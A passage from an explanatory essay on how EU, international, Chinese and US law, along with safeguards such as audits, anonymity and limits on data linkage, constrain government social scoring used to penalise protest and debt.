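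The Dutch data protection authority has already applied these older rules to a government list. The Dutch tax administration recorded suspected fraud in a database called FSV, using its own files and information from other agencies and third parties. The authority found that the database had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The authority reached that conclusion without the AI Act, but by then the tax administration had used the list for years.

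### International agreements and Chinese law

In 2021, UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China could accept this because its government does not regard its credit system as that kind of social scoring. The recommendation is not binding and does not define "social scoring".

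The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it but does not ban social scoring. Each state must assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must also give people a way to complain when an AI system has significantly affected their rights. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, so a government that treats protest as a security threat could try to claim this exemption.

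China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of any automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means. Government agencies may use personal data only as far as their legal duties require. As written, the law forbids what happened in Zhengzhou.

The law is weaker in practice against the state. Agencies need not notify people if doing so would impede the agencies' work. If an agency breaks the rules, its superiors or the data regulator can order it to fix the problem, but the superiors may have wanted the result. The law's list of sensitive information includes religious beliefs, biometric data and location records, but not political opinions.

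### American limits on punishing speech

American constitutional law restricts penalties based on why the government imposed them, not the technology it used. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit because of protected speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit. The rule applies whether the government withholds the benefit over a single post or a lifelong score. A rule like Argentina's might survive if officials applied it to everyone who blocked a road, whatever the cause, because the First Amendment does not protect blocking traffic, but cutting off people's benefits for marching on the sidewalk would be unconstitutional.

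Removing people from welfare immediately would raise a separate legal problem in the United States, where *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) entitles recipients to a hearing before the government stops their payments. In Argentina, the ministry argued that letting people challenge the decision afterwards was enough.

A critic's main difficulty is proving the government's motive. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the critic must show that the speech was a motivating factor, and the government can still win by showing it would have made the same decision anyway. When a score has a hundred inputs, officials can offer plenty of innocent explanations. The professors who challenged the deportation policy had internal government documents and a trial, which someone who has merely lost a travel privilege is unlikely to get.

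The First Amendment also does not restrict private companies, so a bank that drops a protester on its own initiative does not violate the Constitution. But officials may not coerce a company into punishing speech for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

Since January 2026, Texas has banned its public bodies from using AI for social scoring, in terms close to the EU's. The Texas ban goes further by also covering scores that infringe constitutional rights, so a score that penalised lawful protest would be illegal even if the penalty were small and the data relevant.

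### Which safeguards would lower the price of dissent

Suppose again that a state identifies half of all marchers and withdraws services worth 1,200 from each. The effects in this table are invented, but they show where each safeguard acts.

| Safeguard | Chance of losing the services | Loss | Price of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1,200 | 600 |
| Services worth half the total may no longer check the list | 50% | 600 | 300 |
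| Judges cancel 40% of penalties before they start | 30% | 1,200 | 360 |
| Anonymous travel and payment cut identification to 10% | 10% | 1,200 | 120 |
| All three | 6% | 600 | 36 |

The effects multiply, so several imperfect safeguards can achieve more together than one strong one.

Keeping political records separate from records of ordinary conduct would end bundling and protect people from the suspicion of strangers. But the government could still penalize people directly for their political records, for example by having a welfare office check them.

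Barring political data from scores altogether would prevent both. Tirole recommends leaving out divisive issues, especially those from which a government, majority or platform could gain, and information about whom people know. Officials could then no longer lower people's scores because of whom they associate with. Tirole also worries that platforms could reveal flattering or damaging facts about politicians in return for favours such as weaker antitrust enforcement. He wants platforms' political coverage monitored unless entirely independent agencies regulate them.

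A ban on political data is hard to enforce because political activity can affect a score through data that isn't labelled political. Rongcheng's rules lowered the grade of anyone in administrative detention, which could include a protester, and Liu Hu's listing recorded only an unfulfilled judgment. An effective ban would also have to keep penalties for speech and assembly offences out of scores, including penalties imposed by a court.

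Notice and appeal can make the threat against marchers more effective if they clear only people who were penalised by mistake after staying at home. Clearing these bystanders is much fairer to them, but it also gives people more reason to stay at home. An appeal protects marchers only if the judge can reject the penalty itself, as Judge Cormick did in Argentina. The penalty should also wait for the decision, because winning later cannot give someone back the weeks they spent without a bank account.

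Anonymous payment and travel can protect people even when officials break the rules. During Hong Kong's protests in 2019, many people bought metro tickets with cash so that their stored-value cards would not record the trip. But cash also helps people evade taxes and hide money from creditors, and a government can restrict it. Keeping cash available for small purchases and local journeys would carry little risk of serious fraud. Cash would not help welfare recipients keep their payments once police had identified them, because a welfare office has to know whom it is paying.

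Independent audits work best against secret abuse. An auditor who compared Zhengzhou's red codes with infection records would have found 1,317 people who had no medical reason for a code and were linked to the same few banks. Audits do little against a published rule that penalises protest, and they come after the harm. The auditor must also be independent of the people who gave the orders, and Zhengzhou's investigators were not.

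If a government respects its courts, the best protection is probably a ban on political data combined with strict limits on who may check a list. If it doesn't, anonymity protects people better because it keeps the information out of the system.

### The links that debt and fraud control need

Limiting linkage has drawbacks. A court that cannot find a debtor's bank account may be unable to collect a judgment, and a welfare office that cannot check incomes will pay some people who do not qualify. Democracies also use links to put pressure on debtors without directly recovering money. The United States, for example, refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. Many of those parents could pay, and their children need the money.

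These needs don't justify letting every service check every list. Freezing enough of a debtor's bank balance to cover the debt helps the creditor directly. Keeping the debtor out of luxury hotels is also defensible, since the money they would spend there could go towards the debt. Refusing them a seat on a fast train is harder to defend if they need it to get to work. Checking a welfare applicant's income helps show whether they qualify, but attending a march has no bearing on that.

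Legislators could approve each link separately, stating its purpose, the most a person can lose and when the restriction ends. Under such a rule, a court could seize money from a journalist like Liu to cover unpaid damages, but it could not ban him from flying for refusing to apologise. Some debtors who hide their assets as skilfully as Gu did would escape a travel ban that might have made them pay.
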